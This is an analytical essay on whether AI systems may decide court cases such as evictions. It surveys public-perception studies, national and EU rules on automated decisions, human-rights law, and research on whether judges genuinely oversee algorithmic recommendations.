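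### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

People might still distrust a machine that passed such a test. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and if people could understand how it had reached its decision. In some circumstances, they rated the AI proceedings as no less fair.

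The gap had more to do with doubts about an AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about its ability to understand the person in front of it. This is a problem for anyone who defends human judges on the basis of empathy, because doubts about accuracy may fade as machines improve.

The effect of a hearing matters because many people facing eviction or debt claims barely get one. An AI judge that gave them a proper hearing might seem fairer to them than the current process, even if they would prefer a human judge who did the same.

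*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2023), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, reported two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in algorithms was especially low when a case was emotionally complex.

This is some evidence for Briggs's guess that taxpayers would let a robot decide about a kettle but not about a home. However, a case can have serious consequences without being emotionally complex. Maya could lose her home because of a simple comparison of two numbers, and people who see her case as a calculation may accept a machine's decision. A better survey would describe the same dispute several times and change only what the loser stands to lose.

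Both studies also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and few people had discussed a personal problem with a machine by then. People may since have become more willing to accept AI judges because they are used to chatbots, or less willing because they have seen chatbots make mistakes.

Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine they couldn't influence, whereas Americans can influence the courts through judicial appointments. That argument is weaker in England, where an independent commission selects judges and voters have almost no say. Posner gave another reason for leaving close cases to people in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* If a case could go either way, he said, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A tenant who has just lost might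 find little comfort in having a person to argue with.

### Accepting a decision after losing a home

Most people who answer a survey about AI judges have no case before a court, so they can think about the savings to taxpayers or imagine themselves winning. England and Wales have roughly 25 million households, and landlords there bring about 95,000 possession claims a year. In a survey of 1,000 households, only about four would face a claim that year. If all four objected to a machine judge, the overall result would change by less than half a percentage point.

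The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that believing they had been treated fairly made them more willing to accept decisions that went against them. But in many of those encounters, the stakes were much lower than losing a home. A tenant who is being evicted may care much more about the result than about how it was reached, whether a judge or an AI made the decision.

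The tenant's view may also depend on details that a survey leaves out, such as whether the AI judge that "held a hearing" understood her when she tried to explain the missing payment. If it ignored the one fact she thought mattered, a clear explanation of its decision could make her angrier.

A court could not learn much from the number of tenants who appealed because, as in debt claims, it is hard to know why the others did not. It would be more useful to compare how often tenants kept to repayment plans set by a machine with how often they kept to plans set by a judge. A suspended order works only if the tenant pays, and tenants may try harder to keep a promise they made to a person.

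To measure this properly, a court would have to assign similar tenants' cases at random to a human or a machine, which is hard to defend when tenants who lose could become homeless. It could start with small disputes in which an appeal can return the money, but people's acceptance of a machine's ruling on a £200 refund would be weak evidence of how they would react to losing their homes.

People's acceptance of a decision can also be a misleading sign that it is right. A hearing and a clear explanation make a procedure seem fairer even if the decision is wrong, and software can provide both at very little cost. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. A court that judged its software by tenants' satisfaction might therefore choose the system best at consoling tenants over one that wrongly evicted fewer of them.

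## Choosing a legal rule for what may be automated

Even if software weighs hardship well, a court may have no legal power to let it decide cases. That power depends on a rule about what machines may decide, and lawmakers have tried four approaches. They have banned machine decisions in court, allowed automation only where the law leaves no choice, restricted automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and put extra duties on the people who build and use risky systems.

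Maya owes exactly £3,000, so Ground 8 obliges the court to order possession, and a very simple program could compare her arrears with the threshold. Most of the laws discussed here are foreign and don't apply to her, but we can see how they differ by asking which would let a machine evict her if they applied in an English possession court.

### Banning machine decisions in court

India has drafted one of the strictest bans. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would bar any court or tribunal from reaching a judgment, order or finding "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". No authority could relax the ban, and the draft makes no exception for small claims or for cases where both parties would prefer an automated decision.

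The draft also bans AI from predicting how the parties to a case will behave. Courts could not use software to estimate that Tom has a 70% chance of keeping to a repayment plan, even if a judge then made the decision. Otherwise, the draft contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly and would let courts use it for translation, transcription, legal research and summaries.

India had apparently not adopted the regulations by late November 2026. The Supreme Court's AI committee extended the consultation to 15 July, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained*, and on 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the regulations as a draft. Even after adoption, they would not start everywhere at once, because the Chief Justice of India would choose the date for the Supreme Court and the chief justice of each High Court would choose it for the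 courts below.

A ban like this would miss some of the harm that AI already does in court. Outlook India describes an insolvency case in which a tribunal relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the others were misattributed or did not support the point. An appeal tribunal upheld the order without noticing. The false precedents seem to have come from the tribunal's own research using AI, but its members made the order, so no machine decided the case alone. The draft's separate duty to check AI output would have applied, but the responsible officer may skip the check by recording reasons in writing.

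Italy's ban took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the official text of Law 132/2025. When a court uses AI, Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and making orders. In an Italian version of Maya's case, a judge would therefore have to decide both how much she owed and whether she had to leave.

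Article 15 also lets the Ministry of Justice authorise AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act fully applies. *Prime riflessioni sull'IA* (Iannone, 2025) examines how this power fits with judges' autonomy. A minister cannot decide a case, but may influence it by choosing which software the judge can use to prepare it.

Brazil allows much more automation. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the country's courts, set the rules in its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Judges may not use AI to decide cases autonomously, and they must interpret, verify and review what it produces. But software may draw conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including how much compensation someone should get. The resolution classes that software as high risk, which means regular audits and monitoring. Software that drafts supporting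 text for a judgment is low risk as long as the judge supervises it and decides the final version.

A Brazilian judge could therefore receive a reasoned conclusion that Maya must leave and a draft order. Briggs notes that judges there may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, though the court's system must automatically record that it was used. The resolution makes judges fully and personally responsible for their decisions whether they use a tool the court has bought or a private subscription, although Briggs thought this applied only to private subscriptions.

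All these rules are about AI, and a program that checks Maya's arrears may not count as AI. The Indian draft defines AI as a system that infers, learns and generates decisions from data, and leaves out general-purpose software. Italy uses the EU's definition, which is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people, such as one that compares £3,000 with three months' rent. Other laws would probably still stop such a program from evicting anyone, since a court order normally has to come from a judge. But a legislature that wants a person to decide should ban automated orders, whatever software produces them.

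### Automating only where there is no discretion

Germany and Finland let officials fully automate some decisions. Their rules apply to public authorities, not courts, so a judge can still review the result.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, sets two conditions for automating an official decision. Legislation must permit the automation, and the official must have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is latitude that a court will not fully review, such as an examiner's in marking an essay. Even a decision that involves no discretion therefore cannot be automated unless a legislature or minister has approved automation for that type of decision.

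Section 24 of the same Act requires the authority to take into account anything relevant that a person tells it and that the automated process would have missed. In practice this will often mean passing the case to an official.

Finland reformed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a case if it has concluded in advance that nothing in the case needs individual consideration. If parts of a case do need it, the authority may automate the rest once an official has assessed those parts. The software must follow rules that people have written beforehand, which excludes a model that works out its own rules. Anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision must normally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider it.

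*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes the kind of decision that suits these rules. One European system for unemployment benefit checks whether the applicant meets all the conditions, then uses salary records to work out how much to pay and for how long. But simple rules do not guarantee an understandable result. The Swedish town of Trelleborg automated several kinds of welfare decision, and neither its officials nor the software company satisfactorily explained how the system reached them. A journalist had to go to court to get the source code.

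### Limits that depend on the effect on the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. This applies even if the law behind the decision leaves no discretion.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for courts. A member state could pass a law allowing a machine to order evictions, as long as the law protected tenants' rights and interests. Article 22 therefore requires a government to authorise the automation of these decisions in legislation, but it does not permanently reserve them for humans.

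The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general description, saying the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

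The Court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, Article 22 would have given the woman very little protection. The bank could have said a person was involved, and SCHUFA could have said it had only supplied a number.

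National courts have also applied Article 22 to decisions about workers. Biber reports that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud scores and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could affect a possession court even if it keeps a human judge. If the judge almost always accepts software's report that a tenant has reached the arrears threshold, the software effectively determines whether the tenant loses her home, because Ground 8 obliges the judge to order possession once the threshold is met. *SCHUFA* concerned a prediction about someone's behaviour, so it may not extend to a calculation of past debt. But both raise the concern that a machine can decide a case before the person who is supposed to decide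 it becomes involved.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which an organisation may take a fully automated decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would matter most to businesses such as lenders. Under either wording, a national law could authorise automated evictions, so the proposal would not change the answer for a tenant in Maya's position.

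The UK has loosened its version much further. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it provides certain safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision, let her put her case and challenge the result, and arrange human intervention if she asks for it. The stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

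A program that looked only at Maya's arrears would come under the looser rule, while one that also considered the illness behind Tom's debt would come under the stricter rule because it uses health data. Strict rules for health data are justified, but here they give designers a reason to leave out facts that might persuade a court to let a tenant stay.

### Extra duties for risky systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. It classes an AI system as high risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the part the system played.

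Vos pointed out that this definition refers to helping a judge, so it might not cover a system that makes the decision itself. He would find that surprising, and it would be odd for the Act to regulate a tool that helps a judge with research more tightly than one that replaces the judge.

The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". However, the preamble to an EU law is not binding by itself, and no article of the Act repeats this statement. *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian legal article, interprets the Act to mean that AI can serve a judge but never become one. It also agrees with many scholars that the Act has gaps that member states need to fill with their own laws. Italy's Article 15 fills one of these gaps by turning the preamble's statement into a binding rule.

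The duties for high-risk court systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so courts are adopting AI faster than the EU is bringing in its safeguards. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late.

Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) contrasts the EU's approach with the outright prohibitions in the Indian draft. The difference is clearest with software that predicts behaviour, because the Indian draft would ban such predictions from court, while the EU would allow many of them if the supplier could show that it had tested the system and controlled the risks.

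### Applying the rules to one tenant

Here is what each rule would mean for Maya, who owes exactly three months' rent, and for Tom, who owes £10 less:

| Rule, if applied to English courts | Could a machine order Maya to leave? | Could a machine decide Tom's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine decisions in court | No | No |
| Automation only where there is no discretion | Yes, if legislation permitted it | No |
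| EU data protection law | Only if legislation authorised it with safeguards | Only if legislation authorised it with safeguards |
| UK data protection law | It would not prevent this, provided she could ask for human intervention | It would be harder if the machine considered his health |
| EU AI Act | The preamble opposes it, but the Act may not cover a simple program | The preamble opposes it |

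UK data protection law is the only rule in the table that already applies to Maya. The power to make a possession order belongs to the court, and this law doesn't give it to a computer. If Parliament decided to do so, data protection law would be a weak obstacle.

The no-discretion rule gives the most troubling result, since whether a tenant got a human judge could depend on a £10 difference in debt. Parliament could also unintentionally change which cases a machine may decide. Until May 2026, a tenant who owed between two and three months' rent faced mandatory eviction, so under this rule a machine could have ordered it. When Parliament raised the threshold to three months, the same tenant would have gained a human judge, although the reform had nothing to do with automation.

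Even Maya's case involves a little discretion, because the court can give her up to four extra weeks if leaving sooner would cause exceptional hardship. Under a strict German-style rule, a person would have to decide at least that question. Finland's approach would allow a more practical split, in which a judge considered her request for more time and software then produced the order. But Finland also lets the authority decide in advance which cases need individual attention, and a court service under pressure to save money might conclude that very few tenants face exceptional hardship.

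The no-discretion rule also does little to stop machines from deciding difficult facts. Compensation for the damp in Maya's flat is not discretionary, so a machine could set the amount and thereby determine whether she falls below the threshold. Germany's duty to consider what the person says would help, but only if Maya mentioned the damp.

A rule based on serious effects would protect Maya and Tom equally, because both could lose their homes. It can also apply to decisions made outside court. If Maya's landlord used software to refuse every repayment plan, a ban on machine judges would not help her, but Article 22 might, because the refusal could affect her seriously.

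Article 22 does little, though, to separate serious decisions from minor ones. A court would need legislation to automate a ruling on a second-hand kettle, just as it would for an eviction, because both have legal effects. A legislature that wanted to follow Briggs's distinction would have to name the decisions it reserves for people, such as those that take away a home. Brazil's resolution comes closer to measuring seriousness. When its AI committee updates the risk categories, it must consider whether the harm would be hard to reverse and whether it would fall on vulnerable people. But the answer affects how closely the courts audit the software, not who decides the case.

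The ban is the easiest rule to understand and the hardest for a government to weaken quietly. But a ban as broad as India's would probably force Germany to close its automated system for payment orders, which handles far more cases than its judges could. It would also stop two builders from choosing a quick machine ruling on a disputed invoice. It would not keep Maya in her flat, since the human judge would have to make the same order.

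The AI Act might help her more than the ban. Her best hope is that someone finds a mistake in the £3,000, such as a repair bill recorded as rent, and the Act's duties to test software and use suitable data make finding one more likely. But a legislature would have to extend those duties to simple programs, because an arrears calculator can make the same mistake without using AI.

A legislature could also combine these rules. It could list the orders that only a person may make, starting with those that take someone's home. It could allow other orders to be automated only where a statute permits it, and require every court to test its software, however simple. Landlords would still get a predictable threshold, and small claims could still move quickly. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the list, because some creditors would lobby to keep certain types of order off it.

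### Can a machine be an "independent and impartial tribunal"?

Parliament could choose any of these rules, but human rights law might limit what it does. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines their civil rights, as it clearly does in a possession claim. If a machine cannot be such a tribunal, letting one make the only decision in Maya's case would breach the Convention.

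Vos thinks a machine probably cannot qualify, though he can see both sides. His first reason is that its training and programming determine its answers, so it can only imitate independence. He admits that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but says we already allow for that when we call a person independent. His second reason is that a machine has no emotions or empathy.

Article 6 offers little support for the point about emotions, since it does not mention empathy or mercy, and a cold judge can still be independent and impartial. Someone arguing for machines could add that Article 6 does not use the word "human" or even "judge". The European Court of Human Rights has generally defined a tribunal by its function of deciding matters within its powers by applying rules of law through a set procedure. Software could perform that function, and it has no career to protect or friendship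 with the landlord's lawyer to influence its decision.

The Court's rulings on independence give less support to automated judging. The Court looks at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, and what protects them from outside pressure. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), which concerned irregular appointments to an appeal court, it said that the very idea of a tribunal involves judges chosen on merit for their technical competence and moral integrity. A machine might show competence, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess its integrity. The judges were not considering software, however, so a later court could read their words as applying only to human tribunals.

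The stronger objection is that a ministry that owns the software could change it overnight, whereas a minister who dislikes a judge's rulings cannot simply replace the judge. The danger is greatest when the government or a council is a party to the case. An independent body of judges could reduce this danger by controlling the software, publishing its test results and approving every update. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the Court, but it addresses the concern about independence better than giving the machine a sympathetic manner would.

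Article 6 also requires a tribunal to be "established by law", so a court service could not introduce a machine judge without a legal basis. Vos expects that some legislatures will eventually authorise machines to play a part in judicial decisions. In the UK, a court could declare such an Act incompatible with Article 6 but could not strike it down. If Parliament left the Act in force, a tenant would have to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

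Vos also suggests that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, Article 6 may be breached whenever machine learning informs a judicial decision. That seems too broad, because judges rely on assistants' research and experts' evidence without making those people the tribunal. The Convention problem arises if the judge stops deciding. Whether human review prevents that in practice is a separate question.

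A right of appeal might solve part of the problem. The European Court often accepts a first decision by a body that is not an independent tribunal, such as a planning authority, if a proper court can reconsider it fully enough. A government could use this to defend letting a machine decide first and a judge hear any appeal. But the Court has mainly applied this principle to officials and professional bodies. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), a criminal case, it refused to let an appeal excuse a lack of impartiality in an ordinary court of first instance. A government might try to avoid that ruling by calling the machine an administrative service instead of a court, although the tenant would face the same order to leave.

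The appeal would also have to take place before the bailiffs arrived. Even then, Article 6 would guarantee Maya only a fair hearing, because it does not generally control the content of the law the tribunal applies.

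## Making sure the human decision is a real one

Even if Parliament reserved every possession order for a judge, machines could still end up making most of them. At a conference in Switzerland in November 2024, Marc Clément, a presiding judge at the administrative tribunal in Lyon, said authorities could easily get round French and European restrictions on fully automated decisions by having a machine do the calculations and "advise" an official what to decide. As machines improve, nobody will have the time or money to check thousands or millions of decisions about pensions, benefits or immigration. A person can satisfy the rule by signing a list of decisions that a machine has prepared.

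In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) repeated the warning in Oxford a week later. He thought judges would face the same problem and might have to accept an answer they had no time to check, perhaps after a second AI had agreed with the first.

Suppose software summarises Tom's rent account and the letter from his doctor, recommends a possession order and drafts two pages of reasons. The judge has 20 such files to get through that morning. She reads the draft, sees nothing obviously wrong and signs it, without really making the choice the law gave her about whether Tom could stay.

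### Deciding before or after the draft

Briggs doubted whether a litigant in Tom's position would really have a human judge. That seems to depend on what the judge has done before opening the AI's draft. Briggs suggested that procedural rules may have to settle whether judges can ask AI to write the first draft or only to check their own.

Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. He also co-wrote a survey of 112 US federal judges, in which more than 60% had used AI at least once in their judicial work and about 22% used it daily or weekly (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). These figures don't distinguish looking up a precedent from asking who should win, so they don't show how many judges have let AI decide anything.

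Deciding first protects Tom less if the judge has read only an AI summary of his file. In *Invisible judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, writes that every ruling rests on many "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, which badly designed AI can hide. One summary of Tom's case might begin with five late payments in two years, and another with his illness and return to work. Both could be accurate, but the first might make a judge lean towards eviction and the second towards a repayment plan.

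Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, made a similar point at a 2024 event in Toronto. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law* reports that she wanted courts to examine all the steps leading up to a decision. Abdi Aidid, a law professor who spoke with her, said such tools "almost always get embraced as an austerity measure". That motive is a problem for anyone who wants judges to decide first, because a judge who reads the whole file and reaches a decision before opening the draft saves the court little more than the time it takes to write up the reasons.

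### How well people oversee machines

The best-known critique of human oversight, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that an official keep the discretion to disagree, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence to support these policies, because most research suggested that people were bad at telling when a machine was wrong.

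People sometimes trusted the machine too much. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. But people also overruled machines for bad reasons. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how the machine reached its answer did not reliably help, because an explanation could make people more confident in a wrong answer.

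Green also argued that oversight rules can do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and by shifting blame from the managers who bought it to the junior official who approved its output. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed later research on judges and reached a less alarming conclusion, finding no sign that judges were relying too heavily on algorithmic tools. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time and made about as many mistakes as judges who did not see it. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time. In one study of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm by overruling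 it.

The two reviews differ in tone, but neither found that adding a judge to an algorithm reliably produces better decisions. Both are also limited because nearly all the court research concerns American criminal cases in which the tool gave the judge a risk score and perhaps a recommendation. A judge can easily disregard a score, especially if she distrusts it. She would probably find it harder to reject two pages of well-written reasons that cite the right cases, and using them would also save her the work of writing her own.

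### Judges with a chatbot

The largest experiment with language models in court took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 got the chatbot with only a general course on law and technology, and 182 got the general course alone.

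The researchers could read the judges' requests to the chatbot. Nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the answer and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge delegated the substance of the work, asking the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little guidance. The judges had a heavy workload, deciding an average of 115 cases a month, and nothing in the experiment encouraged them to delegate decisions. The training warned them to verify the chatbot's answers, and it seems to have moved them towards narrower tasks such as improving a text.

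In courts where about a fifth of the judges had received the chatbot and the training, 6.3% more cases were resolved than in courts where none had. If those judges accounted for the whole increase, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, which seems a lot for a tool they mostly used to ask questions. Appeals did not rise, and lawyers' ratings broadly supported the researchers' finding that written judgments had not got worse. But it is too early to know how many of the decisions higher courts will overturn, and a wrong decision that nobody appeals would not show up in these figures.

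### A human check that caught nothing

Human review can fail even when no AI is involved. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a debt collector's request for default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. The typical file has 55 pages, which leaves them less than five seconds a page. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of them and awarded less money in another 10%. When the researchers looked at 92 requests, they found that the court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

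The researchers then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and shows the reviewer the passages it relied on. They tested it on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with or without its help. Students with the assistant were 6% more accurate and about 26% faster. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

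The students who had no AI also did far better than the court. In 11 reviews of cases with a fatal defect, unaided students rejected eight, and students with the assistant rejected nine. These numbers are tiny, and the students knew they were being tested. But they had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of questions, which may have mattered more than the software. The researchers think a similar assistant could help with undefended eviction claims, where staff have to search leases and rent records.

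### Why the public may not notice

People may not object if judges approve machine decisions without much thought. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. Among Black liberals, however, adding a reviewer only narrowed the gap.

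A token human review can make a flawed system look legitimate, which Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". A government that wanted to save money could employ a few judges to sign thousands of orders a week, and most people might think that fair. Tom might too, unless he found out how long the judge had spent on his case.

### Suing a judge for relying on AI

A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court because he believed she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, even if they act maliciously. He argued that the immunity should not apply because a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his case because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. She did not decide whether his allegation was true. Eugene Volokh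 explains in Reason that the state judge would have been immune even if it was.

Volokh notes that the litigant could still appeal in the state courts, ask a higher court to order the judge to do her duty, or make a disciplinary complaint. It makes sense to channel complaints this way, since judges could hardly work if everyone who lost a case could sue them. But an appeal court mainly asks whether the result was legally acceptable, and in Tom's case either result might be. Appeal courts also generally respect a judge's discretion, so unless Tom could prove how the judge reached the decision, his appeal could fail even though nobody had exercised discretion.

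If an AI draft is competent, the losing party will struggle to prove from the text that the judge relied on it too much. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring errors, such as invented cases. The court's computer system could supply the evidence if, as in Brazil, it automatically recorded the use of AI. It would help Tom more if it also recorded when the judge opened his documents and what she changed in the draft.

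### Letting people appeal to a human

Governments often propose to let a machine decide first and let anyone who disagrees appeal to a judge. Vos thought this right of appeal would probably increase people's confidence in machines that calculate benefits or damages. But appeals would correct far fewer mistakes than one might expect.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 possession orders and 2% of them are wrong. That is 200 households. If one in ten of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, judges will correct 20 orders and leave 180 standing. The table shows how the result would change under different assumptions, all of them hypothetical:

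| Assumption | Wrong orders made | Wrong orders corrected | Wrong orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten affected households appeals | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Half of them appeal | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| The machine makes half as many mistakes, and one in ten appeals | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| No one has to appeal, and a judge who checks every order catches three-quarters of the mistakes | 200 | 150 | 50 |
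| A judge signs every order without finding any mistakes | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Many defendants never respond to a debt claim, so courts can't assume that most people with a good case will appeal. Green objects that a right to human review after the decision leaves the work to the person the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or be able to use it. A tenant wrongly ordered out of her home has to seek that review while also looking for somewhere to live.

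The remaining mistakes would probably fall more heavily on tenants. Suppose the machine also wrongly refuses 200 orders, and half of those landlords appeal because they have lawyers. Judges would correct 100 mistakes that hurt landlords and only 20 that hurt tenants, although the machine had made the same number of each.

Appeals would also make the machine look more accurate than it is. With 20 successful appeals from 10,000 orders, a minister could announce that the machine was right 99.8% of the time. To estimate the true figure, the court could have judges decide a random sample of cases afresh. In a sample of 500 orders, they should find about ten mistakes, and if those had a common cause, the court could search for other tenants affected by it.

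An appeal is still worth having, especially for a tenant with a lawyer. But the judge who hears it should consider the case afresh. A judge who starts from the machine's reasons and looks for an error in them is in the same position as the judge who signed Tom's draft.

### Choosing a machine

The other usual compromise is to let a machine decide if both sides consent. If both would rather have a quick decision, it seems unkind to make them wait for a person. Vos requires the consent to be free and fully informed. Whether it meets that standard depends on what happens to someone who refuses.

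Suppose Maya sues her landlord over damp in her flat, and the court offers her a ruling from a machine this afternoon or a hearing before a judge in two years. She has a child with asthma, so she picks the machine. Her choice is sensible, but it doesn't show that she would still prefer the machine if a judge were available next month. The government could also get more people to choose the machine by employing fewer judges, which would make the wait for a hearing longer.

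In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes since November 2025, but both sides must opt in. The association says the parties check that the system has understood their submissions before a human arbitrator reviews its draft. Courts could usefully copy the parties' check. If software summarised Tom's file and left out his new job, he could point this out before a judge read the summary.

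The parties in these disputes are usually businesses, and some will have lawyers to advise them on the choice. They could lose money, but probably not their homes. The association plans to extend the service to other industries and higher-value claims, so future users may be less expert.

Parties may also agree to an AI arbitrator long before they have a dispute. National Law Review explains that existing contracts that refer disputes to the association do not automatically opt the parties in to the AI arbitrator, but it advises lawyers drafting new contracts to consider whether to mention AI-assisted arbitration. A tenant whose landlord used such a clause would have to accept it or find another flat. She would be agreeing to let a machine decide a dispute that might arise two years later, about facts neither side could yet know, and few people would call that an informed choice.

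American law puts some limit on removing people from arbitration altogether. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that courts cannot enforce an award made without human involvement under the current Federal Arbitration Act. He suggests that Congress could change this, with safeguards that include informed consent and meaningful court review. Until it does, arbitration providers have good reason to have a person sign every award, but the law sets few requirements for how carefully that person must read it, so the signature could become a formality in private arbitration too.

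Consent would mean more if a court asked for it only after the dispute had begun and the person had received independent advice. She should be able to change her mind until the machine rules, and refusing should not mean a much longer wait. For a possession claim, the online pilot's limit of eight weeks to a first hearing would be a reasonable maximum wait. A court that can't offer a judge within that time has a shortage of judges, which the tenant's consent does not fix.

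### A checklist for courts

A court that reserves a decision for a judge can check whether the judge is really making it. These are the main conditions, with a warning sign for each:

| Condition | What it requires | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power to depart | The judge can reach a different result without needing anyone's permission | Judges have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it |
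| Facts beyond the file | Someone asks the tenant what the documents leave out | The reasons contain nothing that was not already in the software's summary |
| Enough time | The judge can read the key documents and hear both sides | The timetable works only if the judge accepts nearly every draft |
| Reasons in the judge's own words | The judge records a decision and the main reason for it before seeing a recommendation | Tenants with different problems get nearly identical reasons |
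| Disclosure of AI use | The parties learn what the AI did, such as summarising evidence or proposing a result | A party finds out only because the ruling cites a case that does not exist |
| Recorded departure rates | The court publishes how often judges reject recommendations, and in what kinds of case | Judges depart less often than the software is known to be wrong |
| No enforcement before review | Bailiffs wait until a judge has considered the case and any prompt appeal | A tenant wins after the landlord has let the flat to someone else |

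People who are allowed to depart from a tool's recommendation may still find it hard to do so. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), someone who works for a civil society organisation discussed Avola, a tool that recommends decisions on welfare benefits. The caseworker officially has the final say. But caseworkers may be short of time, and agreeing with Avola is much easier than disagreeing, which may require a written report for colleagues who check whether the departure was justified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing as well, and auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed. A court that examines only departures will never discover that people are approving recommendations without scrutiny.

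Written reasons are now weaker evidence that a judge has thought about a case, because AI can write them in any style, including the judge's own. A two-line note that the judge writes before seeing the AI's draft would be better evidence of her thinking than ten pages of polished reasons. In Tom's case, the note might read, "Back at work, can pay £100 a month, landlord can wait." If the final order evicts him, the judge should be able to explain what changed her mind.

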